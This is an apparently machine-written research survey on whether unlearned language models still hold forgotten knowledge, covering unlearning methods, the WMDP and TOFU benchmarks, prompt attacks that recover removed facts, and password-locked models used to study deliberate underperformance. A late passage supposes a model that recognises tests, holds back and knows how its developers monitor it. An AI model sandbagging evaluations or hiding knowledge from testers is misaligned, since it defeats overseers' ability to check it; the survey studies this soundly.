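# Does an unlearned language model still know? Further fine-tuning as a test of ignorance

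## What unlearning is and how its success is usually measured

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a language model while keeping its other abilities. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and what it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into a prediction. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights step by step so that the model gets better at predicting an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further, usually on a small dataset, for instance to make it follow instructions. Neither stage stores a fact in a place where an engineer could look it up and delete it.

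One reason to remove knowledge from a model is to prevent misuse. Companies usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find prompts that get round the refusal. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model without the dangerous knowledge would be safer even then, because it could not reveal it. Another reason is privacy. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) considers a private person with a single Wikipedia article who wants a model to stop answering questions about them, as emerging "right to be forgotten" rules may entitle them to ask. Copyright holders may also want their work removed. IBM's *Mengajar model bahasa besar untuk "melupakan" konten yang tidak diinginkan* describes how a Microsoft team fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B to forget the Harry Potter books, after which the model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and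 director. *TOFU* notes that other researchers later found the model had not completely forgotten the books. The clean alternative is to train a new model without the material, but IBM says this takes months and costs millions of dollars.

### What the methods do to a model

An unlearning method needs two sets of text. The forget set contains the knowledge the model should lose, and the retain set contains material on which the model must perform as well as before.

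Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training text. For a question with a known answer, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token (word or piece of a word) of the answer, averaged over the answer. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, reverses the process: it changes the weights so that the loss on the forget set rises and the old answers become improbable. Gradient difference adds a counterweight. It minimises

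$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{retain}}$$

where α sets how much the retain set counts. Maini and colleagues use the version with α = 1.

The trouble with the first term is that it has no floor. A probability can always shrink further, its logarithm can fall without limit, and the optimiser therefore goes on pushing long after the model has stopped giving the answer. In the experiments of Maini and colleagues some models produced gibberish after two passes over the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, offer a repair for this collapse. Their method, NPO, borrows from techniques that train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and keeps only the rejected half. Write *r* for the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The NPO loss is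 then the average over the forget set of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

with β a positive constant. As *r* goes to zero the loss goes to zero and stops there, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this lower bound for the method's stability. Differentiating the loss shows the mechanism. NPO pushes down the log-probability of each answer just as gradient ascent does, but multiplies the push by 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β). That factor equals 1 at the start, when *r* = 1, and fades as the answer becomes rarer. With β = 1, an answer at a hundredth of its original probability gets about a fiftieth of the push that gradient ascent would give it. As β approaches zero the factor stays near 1 and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

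Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced, modifies a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to a prediction, rather than training on its answers directly. The method draws a random direction **u** once and keeps it fixed. On hazardous text, the forget loss is the squared distance between the activations at a chosen layer and *c*·**u**, where *c* is a large constant. On harmless text, the retain loss is the squared distance between the new activations and those of the original model. RMU minimises the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, and changes the weights of only three layers. This replaces the activations on dangerous topics with large, meaningless ones that later layers cannot process.

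Each of these losses falls when the old answer becomes improbable or when the activations on the old topic turn to noise. Erasing the information from the weights is only one way to produce either change, so none of these losses measures how much information about an answer remains.

### WMDP and TOFU

Much of the evidence on unlearning comes from two benchmarks. One, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions written by academics and technical consultants. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) reports that roughly 1,270 are on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to the hazardous kind, because publishing a list of truly dangerous facts would itself be dangerous. Unlearning methods are not supposed to train on the questions. Li and colleagues took their biology forget set from research papers and their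 cybersecurity one from GitHub, so the questions test whether the forgetting carries over to the subject as a whole.

Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns 25%. The tester takes the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it scores highest as the next token. To test the knowledge that should survive unlearning, researchers commonly use MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects on which guessing also earns 25%.

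TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, gives the experimenter more control. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with names, birthplaces, parents, prizes and book titles, and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. A researcher fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs, then uses an unlearning method to try to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10%), called the forget set. Because the authors appear nowhere else, the researcher can also fine-tune a second copy of the base model on only the remaining authors. This copy, called the retain model, shows how a model behaves when it has never been trained on the forget set.

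TOFU's main score, forget quality, compares the unlearned model with that second copy, the retain model. Both models get a truth ratio for every question in the forget set, which is the average probability of five wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrase of the right one, with both adjusted for length. The ratio is low when a model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Forget quality is the *p*-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of whether the two models' ratios could come from the same distribution. A value below 0.05 means that the models are statistically distinguishable. A value near 1 means that the test found no difference, but it can still miss one, especially on the smallest forget set, which has only 40 questions. A second score, model utility, combines performance on the remaining authors, on real authors and on general facts.

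### A good score, and what it leaves open

On WMDP, success means a score near 25% on the forgotten subject and almost no change elsewhere. Li and colleagues got close to this with RMU on Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Its accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% in biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% in cybersecurity, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Three older methods did much worse on the same model. SCRUB, the best of them in biology, reduced accuracy there only to 43.8% and lowered the MMLU score by seven points.

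RMU's 31.2% is still clearly above chance, since guessing on about 1,270 questions would score within 2.5 points of 25% in 95% of cases. The excess may come from remaining knowledge or from clues in the wording of the options. RMU also badly damaged performance on virology and computer security, the two MMLU subjects closest to the unlearned ones, which the overall MMLU average doesn't show.

None of the four baseline methods that Maini and colleagues tested on TOFU achieved a forget quality above the passing threshold of 0.05 on the 1% forget set. On larger sets, the models with high forget quality had become useless for anything else. Newer methods pass, with values above 0.9.

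Both scores, however, describe answers to one fixed form of question, and Maini and colleagues already warned that a method might change the model's output only for questions close to that form. Multiple-choice scoring is especially narrow because it records only which letter the model ranks first. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that had gone through unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento sobre* (2026), accuracy had dropped towards chance, but when the two researchers kept the same weights and compared the probabilities of the full text of each option, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right one first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

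Li and colleagues tested RMU on Yi-34B, a larger model, by running an automated search for a string of text that would make the model give the answer. The search succeeded on the original model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced only gibberish after 2,500. This result is encouraging, but it rests on one question from biology and one from cybersecurity. Li and colleagues also conceded that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes three layers.

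### Asking in other words

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of measurement in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 TOFU authors, then applied six unlearning methods. Two work through the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. These looked weak from the start, and their forget quality fell to 0.006 or less on the 10% forget set. The other four change the weights: NPO, RMU, SimNPO (a simplified NPO), and AltPO, which also trains the model towards plausible substitute answers.

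Only these four went on to the harder test, which covered the 40 questions about two authors in the 1% forget set. A second language model rewrote each question in eight styles, including role-play, appeals to authority, false system instructions, hypothetical framing and passages to complete. When a prompt failed, this model revised it and tried again. A third model, fine-tuned on TOFU as a judge, scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it contained, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak.

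| Method | Forget quality, 1% forget set | Replies that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

In the first column, SimNPO is almost indistinguishable from a model that was never trained on the two authors, yet the second column shows that it leaks information about them nearly as often as a model that has unlearned nothing. Forget quality compares the probabilities of prepared answers and does not measure how often the model produces a correct one. Elaborate prompts explain little of the gap, since the most direct style, close to a plain question, drew leaks in 77.5% to 82.5% of cases. Multiple choice drew the fewest leaks, 45% to 50% for three of the methods and 70% for RMU. If this holds more widely, the multiple-choice format that WMDP uses is one of those that make unlearning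 look more successful.

The leak rates are probably too high. A human annotator checked ten replies and agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge counted a leak even though the model had invented something false. One of these replies said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when the right answer was a florist and a game developer. A model could also guess some of the correct answers. The study highlights that the SimNPO model recovered Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace, Kuwait City, but a model that had never heard of him might well guess that from his name. It would be much less likely to guess that he won the Prix Goncourt, which the AltPO model recovered almost word for word.

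Running the same attack on a model that never saw the two authors would show how much of the leakage is guesswork, but Gupta and colleagues give no such figure. *Nullify* (2026) gives one for a different model and a stricter measure, the share of replies that contain the exact answer phrase. Across six families of attack, a model trained without the forget set "leaked" 9.5% of the time on average, against 39.1% for the original model. For fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice prompts the two rates were close, at 21.0% and 28.5% respectively. A model can therefore guess some answers, and how often it does so depends on the form of the question. But guessing can hardly account for whole sentences of invented biography. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reports a similar weakness outside TOFU, on WMDP, after testing eight methods on three families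 of models.

A natural response is to make the test harder. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) reports the usual WMDP and MMLU scores along with the highest accuracy achieved by any of a varied set of adversarial prompts. This is a better measure than accuracy on the standard prompt, but it is still only a lower bound on what the model can produce, because another prompt could raise it. Another result from Gupta and colleagues shows how misleading a partial search can be. They also put the 40 questions to the same four models in seven other languages, without any tricks, and only 33 of 1,116 replies, just under 3%, crossed their threshold for a leak. They used a different measure here, based on overlapping words, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but a tester who had tried only translations would have concluded that the facts were gone.

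*Nullify* presents a method of the same name that steers a model's activations without any training. Its average leak rate is 9.5%, the same as that of a model trained without the forget set, so a model can have a low leak rate while its weights still hold every fact. Nobody can try every prompt, and failing to find a leak doesn't settle the question Deeb and Roger ask, which is whether unlearning removes information from the weights or only makes it harder to reach. To investigate this, researchers began to train the unlearned model again instead of looking for better questions.

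## What it can mean to say that a model does not know

Whether further training can show that a fact is gone depends on what "gone" means. Researchers use at least four senses, and a model can be ignorant in one but not another. A model is behaviourally ignorant if no prompt that anyone has tried yields the answer. It is counterfactually ignorant if it is just like a model trained without the material, and informationally ignorant if its weights carry no trace of what the answer was. It is practically ignorant if having the model makes the answer no easier to get than it already was. Each sense requires a different kind of proof, and a tester can completely prove only behavioural ignorance from the finished model.

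### Behavioural: no tried prompt yields the answer

To claim behavioural ignorance, a tester has to fix a set of prompts and a rule for which replies count as giving the answer. The model is ignorant in this sense if none of its replies to those prompts gives the answer under that rule. This is apparent ignorance, and a log of the prompts and replies is enough to prove it, because the claim covers only the prompts in the log.

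Ignorance needs its own definition, because a model can fall short of a standard for knowing a fact and still produce it. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) cites a widely used definition from 2019, under which a language model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". But models can get one wording right and another with the same meaning wrong. This raises the question of whether a model must get every paraphrase right to count as knowing, and whether it can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami without knowing that he lives in Miami. The stricter the standard for knowledge, the more easily a model counts as ignorant. If knowing a fact requires getting fifty out of fifty paraphrases right, a model that fails only one does not know it, even though anyone can get the fact by using one of the other forty-nine. Someone who wants the fact removed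 therefore needs the model to fail on all fifty.

Even a very large number of attempts can miss something. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels to three ordinary models that had not gone through unlearning, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They define knowledge of a question *q* relative to a scoring method *S*, as the share of pairs of a correct answer *a* and a plausible wrong answer *ã* in which *S* ranks the correct one higher:

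$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

Here Ω is the set of all such pairs. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities. For the internal score, the researchers trained a simple classifier on other questions to judge from the model's activations whether an answer is right. By this measure, the models held on average 40% more knowledge than their output probabilities showed. The gap was 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma.

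For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the right answer to the list by hand, and in 9% of the questions the classifier ranked it above every wrong one. Luck may explain some of these cases, especially where the model gave few different wrong answers, and the classifier only had to recognise an answer it was given. But a tester who had asked each question 1,000 times would have concluded in all of these cases that the model did not know the answer.

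### Counterfactual: like a model that never saw the material

Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the same data can produce many slightly different models. Write *D* for the training data, *F* for the forget set, Θ_R for a model trained from scratch on *D* without *F*, and Θ′ for the unlearned model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state the exact requirement as

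$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$$

where 𝓛 stands for the probability distribution over all the models that a procedure could have produced. Hardly any method for large models can meet this, so most researchers ask only that the two distributions lie within some tolerance of each other. The distance may compare weights or behaviour. One popular version, which comes from the theory of private data analysis, requires for every set *S* of possible outcomes that

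$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta$$

and the same with the two models exchanged, for small ε and δ.

TOFU's forget quality tests for ignorance in the counterfactual sense, because it compares the unlearned model with a retain model. WMDP has no such reference model, so Yoon and colleagues classify it as a measure of how well a method suppresses a capability. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for the counterfactual sense, which would exclude both NPO and RMU.

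Proving ignorance in this sense requires the reference model, and for a large language model, that means doing the training that unlearning was supposed to avoid. Yoon and colleagues accept substitutes, such as a smaller-scale retraining or the last version saved before the model saw the forget set, if the researcher says what the substitute leaves out.

A model trained on an example can have nearly the same weights as one that never saw it, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Each training step adjusts the weights using an average over a small batch of examples, and different batches can produce almost the same adjustment. In experiments on standard models, the researchers replaced batches that contained an unwanted example with batches that did not, and ended up with nearly identical weights. A developer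 could therefore leave a model untouched and still present a plausible training history in which it never saw the example. Thudi and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove this kind of unlearning from the weights, only from an auditable record of the procedure.

A model can also be ignorant in the counterfactual sense and still give the answer. Yoon and colleagues point out that a retrained model may do so if a duplicate, a paraphrase or an independent source remains in the training data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) adds that a model can reproduce removed content by generalising from what remains. A developer may remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and still get a model that draws something very like him. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) puts equivalence with a retrained model at the top of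 a three-step ladder and associates it with a defence that holds against every attacker, including one who has the weights, but equivalence does not guarantee such a defence.

### Informational: the weights would not differ had the answer been different

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use the example of whether the World Health Organization (WHO) dates from 1948, the right answer, or 1949. If unlearning has removed this fact, the resulting weights should not be predictably different from those it would produce if the WHO dated from 1949 and all the training texts said so. The weights may differ by chance, as they do between two runs of the same training, but not because of the year.

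Let *Y* be the answer, treated as a random variable, θ the weights after the original training, and *U* the unlearning process. *U* fully removes the information about the question if and only if

$$I(U(\theta);Y) = 0$$

The quantity *I* is the mutual information between the weights and the answer. It equals H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *U*(θ)), the uncertainty about the answer before one sees the weights minus the uncertainty afterwards. If two years are equally likely, H(*Y*) is one bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. Zero mutual information means that somebody who doesn't already know the year could study the weights with unlimited time and computing power and still do no better than toss a coin. The word "ignorance", used without a qualifier, properly refers to this sense.

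Testing directly whether the weights still hold information about the year would be laborious. A researcher would train many models, half on texts that say 1948 and half on texts that say 1949, make each of them unlearn the year, and look for any method that can tell from the resulting weights which year a model was taught. Finding one would prove that some information remains and set a lower bound on how much. For example, a method that names the right year 90% of the time shows that the weights hold at least 0.53 of the one bit needed to distinguish the two years. Failing to find one would not prove that the information is gone, since a better method might succeed.

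Proof that a model does not know an answer has to come from how it was trained. If nothing in the training depended on the answer, the weights cannot depend on it either. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) likewise derive that, when pretraining data is filtered, a model trained only on the safe data has zero mutual information with the excluded data, provided the two datasets are independent. They add that this result covers only the particular documents left out, and that the safe data may still teach the same task.

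Deeb and Roger have only one model and one history, so they have to estimate the mutual information. They fine-tune the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and check its accuracy on others. They treat high accuracy as proof that the mutual information is high. If accuracy is near chance, they conclude that it is "probably low".

The informational and counterfactual senses do not imply each other. Suppose that the WHO's founding year also appears in a document outside the forget set. A model retrained without the forget set would still give the year, so an unlearned model that does the same is ignorant in the counterfactual sense, although its weights depend on the answer. Or suppose that an unlearning method removes all information about the year from the weights but leaves a model that produces gibberish whenever the WHO comes up. That model is ignorant in the informational sense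 but not in the counterfactual sense, because a model trained without the forget set would not produce gibberish.

### Practical: the answer costs as much as elsewhere

Deeb and Roger concede that safety may not require removing information from a model, because making it hard to access may be enough. The practical sense of ignorance makes this precise. A model is ignorant in this sense if using it does not reduce the minimum money, time and skill that a given person would need to get the answer and check that it is right.

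Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply some of the mathematics. Standard information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom an intercepted coded message contains the enemy's plans just as surely as a plain one would. They limit the observer to a family 𝒱 of methods of prediction. The usable information that *X* gives about *Y* is then

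$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

where each H is the lowest average loss that any method in 𝒱 can reach, without *X* in one case and with it in the other. Let *X* be the weights of an unlearned model. If 𝒱 contains every possible method, the formula gives ordinary mutual information, and a value of zero is ignorance in the informational sense. If 𝒱 contains only the prompts that a tester tried, a value of zero comes close to behavioural ignorance. For the practical sense, 𝒱 would contain whatever a given attacker can afford.

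The practical sense of ignorance compares a model with other sources, so a model that immediately answers "1948" when asked when the WHO was founded counts as ignorant of the date, because a search engine is just as quick. If someone publishes a secret hidden in a model's weights, the model becomes ignorant of it in this sense, even though its weights haven't changed. The practical sense is about how much help a model gives, which is often what people care about, but "not knowing" is a strange name for that.

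Half of the proof is easy, since anyone can check how much effort it takes to find the answer elsewhere. The other half needs a lower limit on the effort required by any attack on the model, including attacks nobody has thought of. A successful attack gives only an upper limit. Deeb and Roger prefer the stricter informational standard largely for this reason, as researchers who tried to assess resistance to clever prompts directly have overestimated it.

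### A model that says it does not know

Professed ignorance, in which a model replies that it does not know, differs from all four. A developer can train a model to reply this way without removing any knowledge, and Yoon and colleagues count such training as refusal. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a method of this type in *Unlearners Can Lie*. The model often refused to answer open questions about the biology it was meant to forget, but its accuracy on the WMDP multiple-choice questions stayed high. They call this masked knowledge.

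The researchers also tested how much a refusal means. One check was to ask a second time and count how many refusals remained. Another was to add a fifth option, "I don't know", to each multiple-choice question. Some models that had undergone gradient ascent chose it very often, but they kept choosing it when the researchers replaced its text with "I like the weather in California". When the researchers shuffled the options, the rate fell towards chance, because the models had been picking a position on the list.

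The opposite mismatch also occurs. When Gu and colleagues asked an RMU model about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risks to the heart, it made up a description instead of admitting ignorance. Their own method, ReVa, fine-tunes an RMU model to refuse such questions, and the resulting model refuses nearly twice as often over two rounds of questioning as one trained with the next-best method. They regard the result as more honest, but whether it is depends on what RMU has done to the weights. If RMU merely obscures knowledge, as Li and colleagues, who developed it, suspected, ReVa produces a model that denies knowing facts still stored in its weights. Even a model retrained without the material, which really lacks the facts, may well invent a plausible answer instead of saying that it doesn't know.

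### One parameter that remembers and does not show it

Rosati and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand. The model has one parameter, θ, and always outputs θ. The loss on an example with label *y* is ½(θ − *y*)², so a training step with step size η moves θ a fraction η of the way towards *y*. The fact to be learned is a label *Y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. All other examples are neutral, with label 0.

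Start at θ = 0 with η = 0.5, and train on *Y* first. The parameter moves halfway, to 0.5·*Y*. Nine neutral examples follow, and each one halves it. The final value is

$$\theta = 0.5 \times 0.5^{9} \times Y = \frac{Y}{1024} \approx 0.001\,Y$$

The loss on *Y* is now ½(1 − 1/1024)², or about 0.499. A parameter never trained on *Y* would still be at 0, with a loss of 0.5. With step size 0.5, each further step on *Y* halves the remaining distance from any starting point, so both parameters take practically the same time to reach a given lower loss. The head start saves about a seven-hundredth of a step. Comparing this run with one that puts *Y* last shows that the order of training matters much more.

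| Training | Final parameter | Loss on *Y* | Steps on *Y* until the loss is below 0.01 | Information about *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Y*, then nine neutral examples | ±0.001 | 0.499 | 3 | 1 bit |
| Nine neutral examples, then *Y* | ±0.5 | 0.125 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Neutral examples only | 0 | 0.500 | 3 | 0 bits |

A tester who measures loss or relearning time cannot tell the first and third rows apart, even though the sign of θ reveals *Y* with certainty in one and θ holds no information about *Y* in the other. Mutual information depends on whether someone could in principle read a trace, not on how large the trace is.

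The result of a behavioural test depends on what counts as an answer. A tester who accepts only outputs near +1 or −1 will record a failure, but one who looks at the sign of the same output will get the right answer every time. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found more knowledge when they compared full answers instead of letters.

In the practical sense, too, the parameter doesn't count as ignorant if someone thinks of checking its sign, which takes no effort. The slow relearning measures how much work one particular attack takes, and it is a poor attack because a person who fine-tunes on *Y* must already have *Y*. The counterfactual verdict depends on the choice of distance. The outputs of the first and third models differ by only a thousandth, but the models completely fail the definition with ε and δ, because "θ is exactly 0" is always true of one and never of the other.

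The example works only with perfect precision. If the developer rounds the parameter to two decimal places, it becomes 0 and the bit is lost. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is added to the parameter, its sign is right only about 54% of the time. Rosati and colleagues say that their result holds only without noise. Real training is noisy, but a large model has billions of weights, and faint traces in many of them could add up.

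### Hard cases

Suppose a model gives an answer only after receiving a password. Testers who don't have the password will see a model that appears to have forgotten the answer. But the answer is still in the weights, and someone with access to them can get it without the password if they can disable the check. Researchers have tested whether further training disables the check in such password-locked models.

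If the weights contain the answer in encrypted form and the key is kept elsewhere, there is no check to disable. The model is no use as a source of the answer to anyone without the key, so it is ignorant in the practical sense. Whether it is ignorant in the informational sense depends on the cipher. Xu and colleagues use the example of RSA, a common system in which anyone may know the key for encrypting. Unlimited computation could undo the encryption, so the encrypted text has the same mutual information with the answer as the plain text, but its usable information is close to zero for a reader with realistic computing power.

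But there are also ciphers that no amount of computation can break. For example, a coin toss could set a key *K* to +1 or −1, and the weights could store only the product of *K* and the label *Y*. The product is positive half the time whatever *Y* is, so the mutual information between the weights and *Y* is exactly zero. Yet anyone who has *K* can recover *Y* by multiplying the product by *K*. Deeb and Roger's definition covers only what the weights reveal on their own, so it misses a fact that they reveal only in combination with something else.

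A model may also be able to work out a forgotten fact from the material it retains. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model meant to forget that Paris is the capital of France must also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. If it keeps that sentence and knows where the tower stands, it can infer that Paris is the capital. In the counterfactual sense, the model can do this and still count as not knowing the fact, because a retrained model could do the same, but in the informational sense it still knows the fact, because the retained sentences would have been different had the capital been Lyon. Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by restricting their definition to questions that are practically impossible to guess, such as the choice between 1948 and 1949. One could also measure the mutual information conditional on the retained material, but a fact that follows from that material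 would then automatically count as removed.

Skills fit the definitions least well. "How to write a program" could not have had a different answer, so nothing can serve as *Y*. Some ingredients of a skill, such as the syntax of a programming language, are facts, but Deeb and Roger say that their test does not cover capabilities like coding, because practice on some tasks improves performance on others. The counterfactual sense does apply to skills. Yoon and colleagues consider a model trained without permission on another model's worked solutions to mathematical problems. Such a model may refuse to reproduce any of the solutions and still be better at mathematics because of them. By the counterfactual standard, it has unlearned them only if it is no better at new problems than a model that never saw them.

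| Case | Behavioural | Counterfactual | Informational | Practical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers only after a password | Ignorant, if no tester has the password | Not ignorant | Not ignorant | Not ignorant for the holder; for others, depends on how hard the lock is to remove |
| The weights hold the fact in encrypted form, with the key elsewhere | Ignorant, if no tester has the key | Not ignorant by its weights; possibly ignorant by its behaviour | Depends on the cipher | Ignorant for everyone without the key |
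| The fact follows from retained material | Not ignorant, if the model draws the inference | Ignorant | Not ignorant, but Deeb and Roger exclude such questions | Depends on how much work the inference saves |
| A skill | Depends on the tasks tried | Ignorant, if no better than a model trained without the material | No verdict | Depends on the cost of getting the work done elsewhere |

### Which sense matters for which purpose

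The practical sense is the right target for preventing misuse, because a would-be poisoner gains nothing from a model that is harder to use than a library, whatever its weights contain. But since nobody can reliably establish the minimum effort an attack would take, a developer who releases the weights has reason to aim for the informational sense. If the weights contain no information about a fact that no one can guess, no attack on the weights alone can recover it. This safer standard isn't available for skills or for facts that a capable model can derive, so for those the developer still has to estimate how much effort an attack would take.

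Privacy needs two senses of not knowing, because people want different things. Article 17 of the European Union's data protection law gives individuals a right to have their data erased. Researchers often read it as extending to models trained on the data, though Bogen and colleagues stress that this is still in dispute. An erasure request concerns particular records, so it calls for the counterfactual sense. On Thudi and colleagues' account, the company would have to prove its compliance through an audit of what it did. But erasing those records may not help someone who wants strangers to stop learning her address from a model, since the model may also have learned it from a website that she never complained about. She needs the model not to know the address in the informational sense, or at least to withhold it reliably.

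A model that might act against its developers could use its knowledge without anyone writing a clever prompt. It might also recognise a test and hold back, so prompts that fail to draw out the knowledge are weak evidence that it is gone. If the developers control what else the model can reach, it doesn't matter how hard the information is to get elsewhere. The informational sense is therefore the relevant one, because it concerns whether the information, for instance how the developers monitor the model, is in the weights. But it doesn't account for what the model can work out. Given enough time to think, a model may rederive what its developers removed, and the better models get at reasoning, the more facts they can recover.

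## Why surviving further training is taken as evidence of ignorance

When a tester fine-tunes an unlearned model and it still gives no answer, that is one more failure to get the answer out, much like a failed prompt. Researchers give it more weight because they expect fine-tuning to work where prompts do not. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. If the model still held the knowledge, suitable fine-tuning would bring it out.
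2. The fine-tuning that the tester tried was suitable and strong enough.
3. The knowledge did not come out.

Therefore the model probably no longer holds it.

Only premise 3 is an observation. Premise 1 is a general claim about how models store knowledge, and it may have exceptions. Premise 2 is about one experiment. It can be false because the tester set the learning rate too low, stopped too early or used poor examples, or because the developer trained the model to resist fine-tuning.

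If the answer does come back, a different argument applies:

1. After fine-tuning, the model gives the answer more often than guessing would explain.
2. The fine-tuning did not itself teach the model the answer.

Therefore the model held the answer before the fine-tuning.

Suppose a model has been made to forget that the WHO was founded in 1948. If the tester fine-tunes it on a text that gives the year, a correct answer afterwards shows only that the model can learn. But if the training text gives only the founding years of other organisations and the model then answers "1948", the year most likely came from the weights from before this training. The test therefore works only if the training facts do not help the model answer questions about the test facts.

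### Why recovery can come close to proof

Write θ′ for the weights of the unlearned model, θ″ for its weights after fine-tuning and *Y* for the answer. If the fine-tuning data add nothing about *Y* to what θ′ already reveals, then

$$I(\theta'';Y) \le I(\theta';Y)$$

Fine-tuning computes new weights from the old weights θ′ and the new data, so it cannot create information about *Y* that both lack. If the fine-tuned model beats chance on *Y*, the old weights must have held information about it, and the accuracy sets a minimum for how much. If the fine-tuned model does no better than chance, the old weights may still have held any amount, because the fine-tuning may have destroyed the information or failed to make the model use it.

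The condition is slightly stronger than requiring that the training data not mention the answer. In the unbreakable cipher example, a training text that happened to contain the key *K* would carry no information about *Y* by itself, but it would let the model work out *Y*. Such a coincidence is unlikely with ordinary facts.

If a model answers correctly after further training, a tester can check whether luck or the training itself explains the result. Asking more questions reduces the role of luck. A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions has less than a one in a billion chance of getting 60 right. To check whether the training taught the answers, the tester can give the same training to a model that never saw the forget set. But if the model still fails after further training, the tester can't rule out that the knowledge remains, because nobody can try every possible attack.

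### Password-locked models

*The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis* (Carlsmith, 2023) states a general form of premise 1. The hypothesis is that, with rare exceptions, if a model that is not wildly superhuman can do a task, and people can check whether it has done it, existing training methods can get the model to do it. The people need not be able to do the task themselves. In an example Carlsmith borrows, only someone who had hacked a computer could make a blue banana appear on its screen, so the owner could recognise a successful hack without being able to carry one out. Forgotten facts should be an easier case, since the tester has the right answers and can train the model on some of them directly.

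Testing the premise requires a model known to have knowledge or abilities it does not show. An unlearned model is unsuitable because what it still knows is in dispute. In *Password-locked models*, Roger (2023) suggested using models that perform well only when given a password as stand-ins for models that underperform on purpose.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained a strong model to imitate good answers when the prompt contains a password and the answers of a much weaker model when it doesn't. For programming problems, they locked Deepseek-7B-Coder and used the far smaller Pythia-1B as the weak model. The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. In 80% of the training examples without the password, they inserted other text, such as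 "Swordfish are the best fish", so the model could not simply treat any added text as the password.

The researchers then tried to unlock the models by fine-tuning them without the password, and tested them on held-out problems. Because the score with the password shows what a locked model can do, any shortfall from that score is a failure of the fine-tuning and not a lack of ability. Someone testing an unlearned model cannot tell which of the two explains a low score.

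On tasks that call for a long answer, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the locked performance, and 512 demonstrations worked hardly better than four. On MMLU, recovery took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a one-letter answer gives the model less information than a full worked solution and is easier to memorise. Tests of unlearning that use WMDP face the same problem, because its format is the same as MMLU's. A tester who expects one demonstration to be enough, and so trains on only a handful of multiple-choice questions, could easily miss knowledge that a few hundred would bring out.

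Fine-tuning on problems from one domain also usually restored performance in the others about as well as fine-tuning on problems from every domain, although this varied on MMLU. This usually held even when each domain had its own password. Relearning tests that train a model on some forgotten facts and then test it on others rely on the same kind of generalization.

#### Where the unlocking failed

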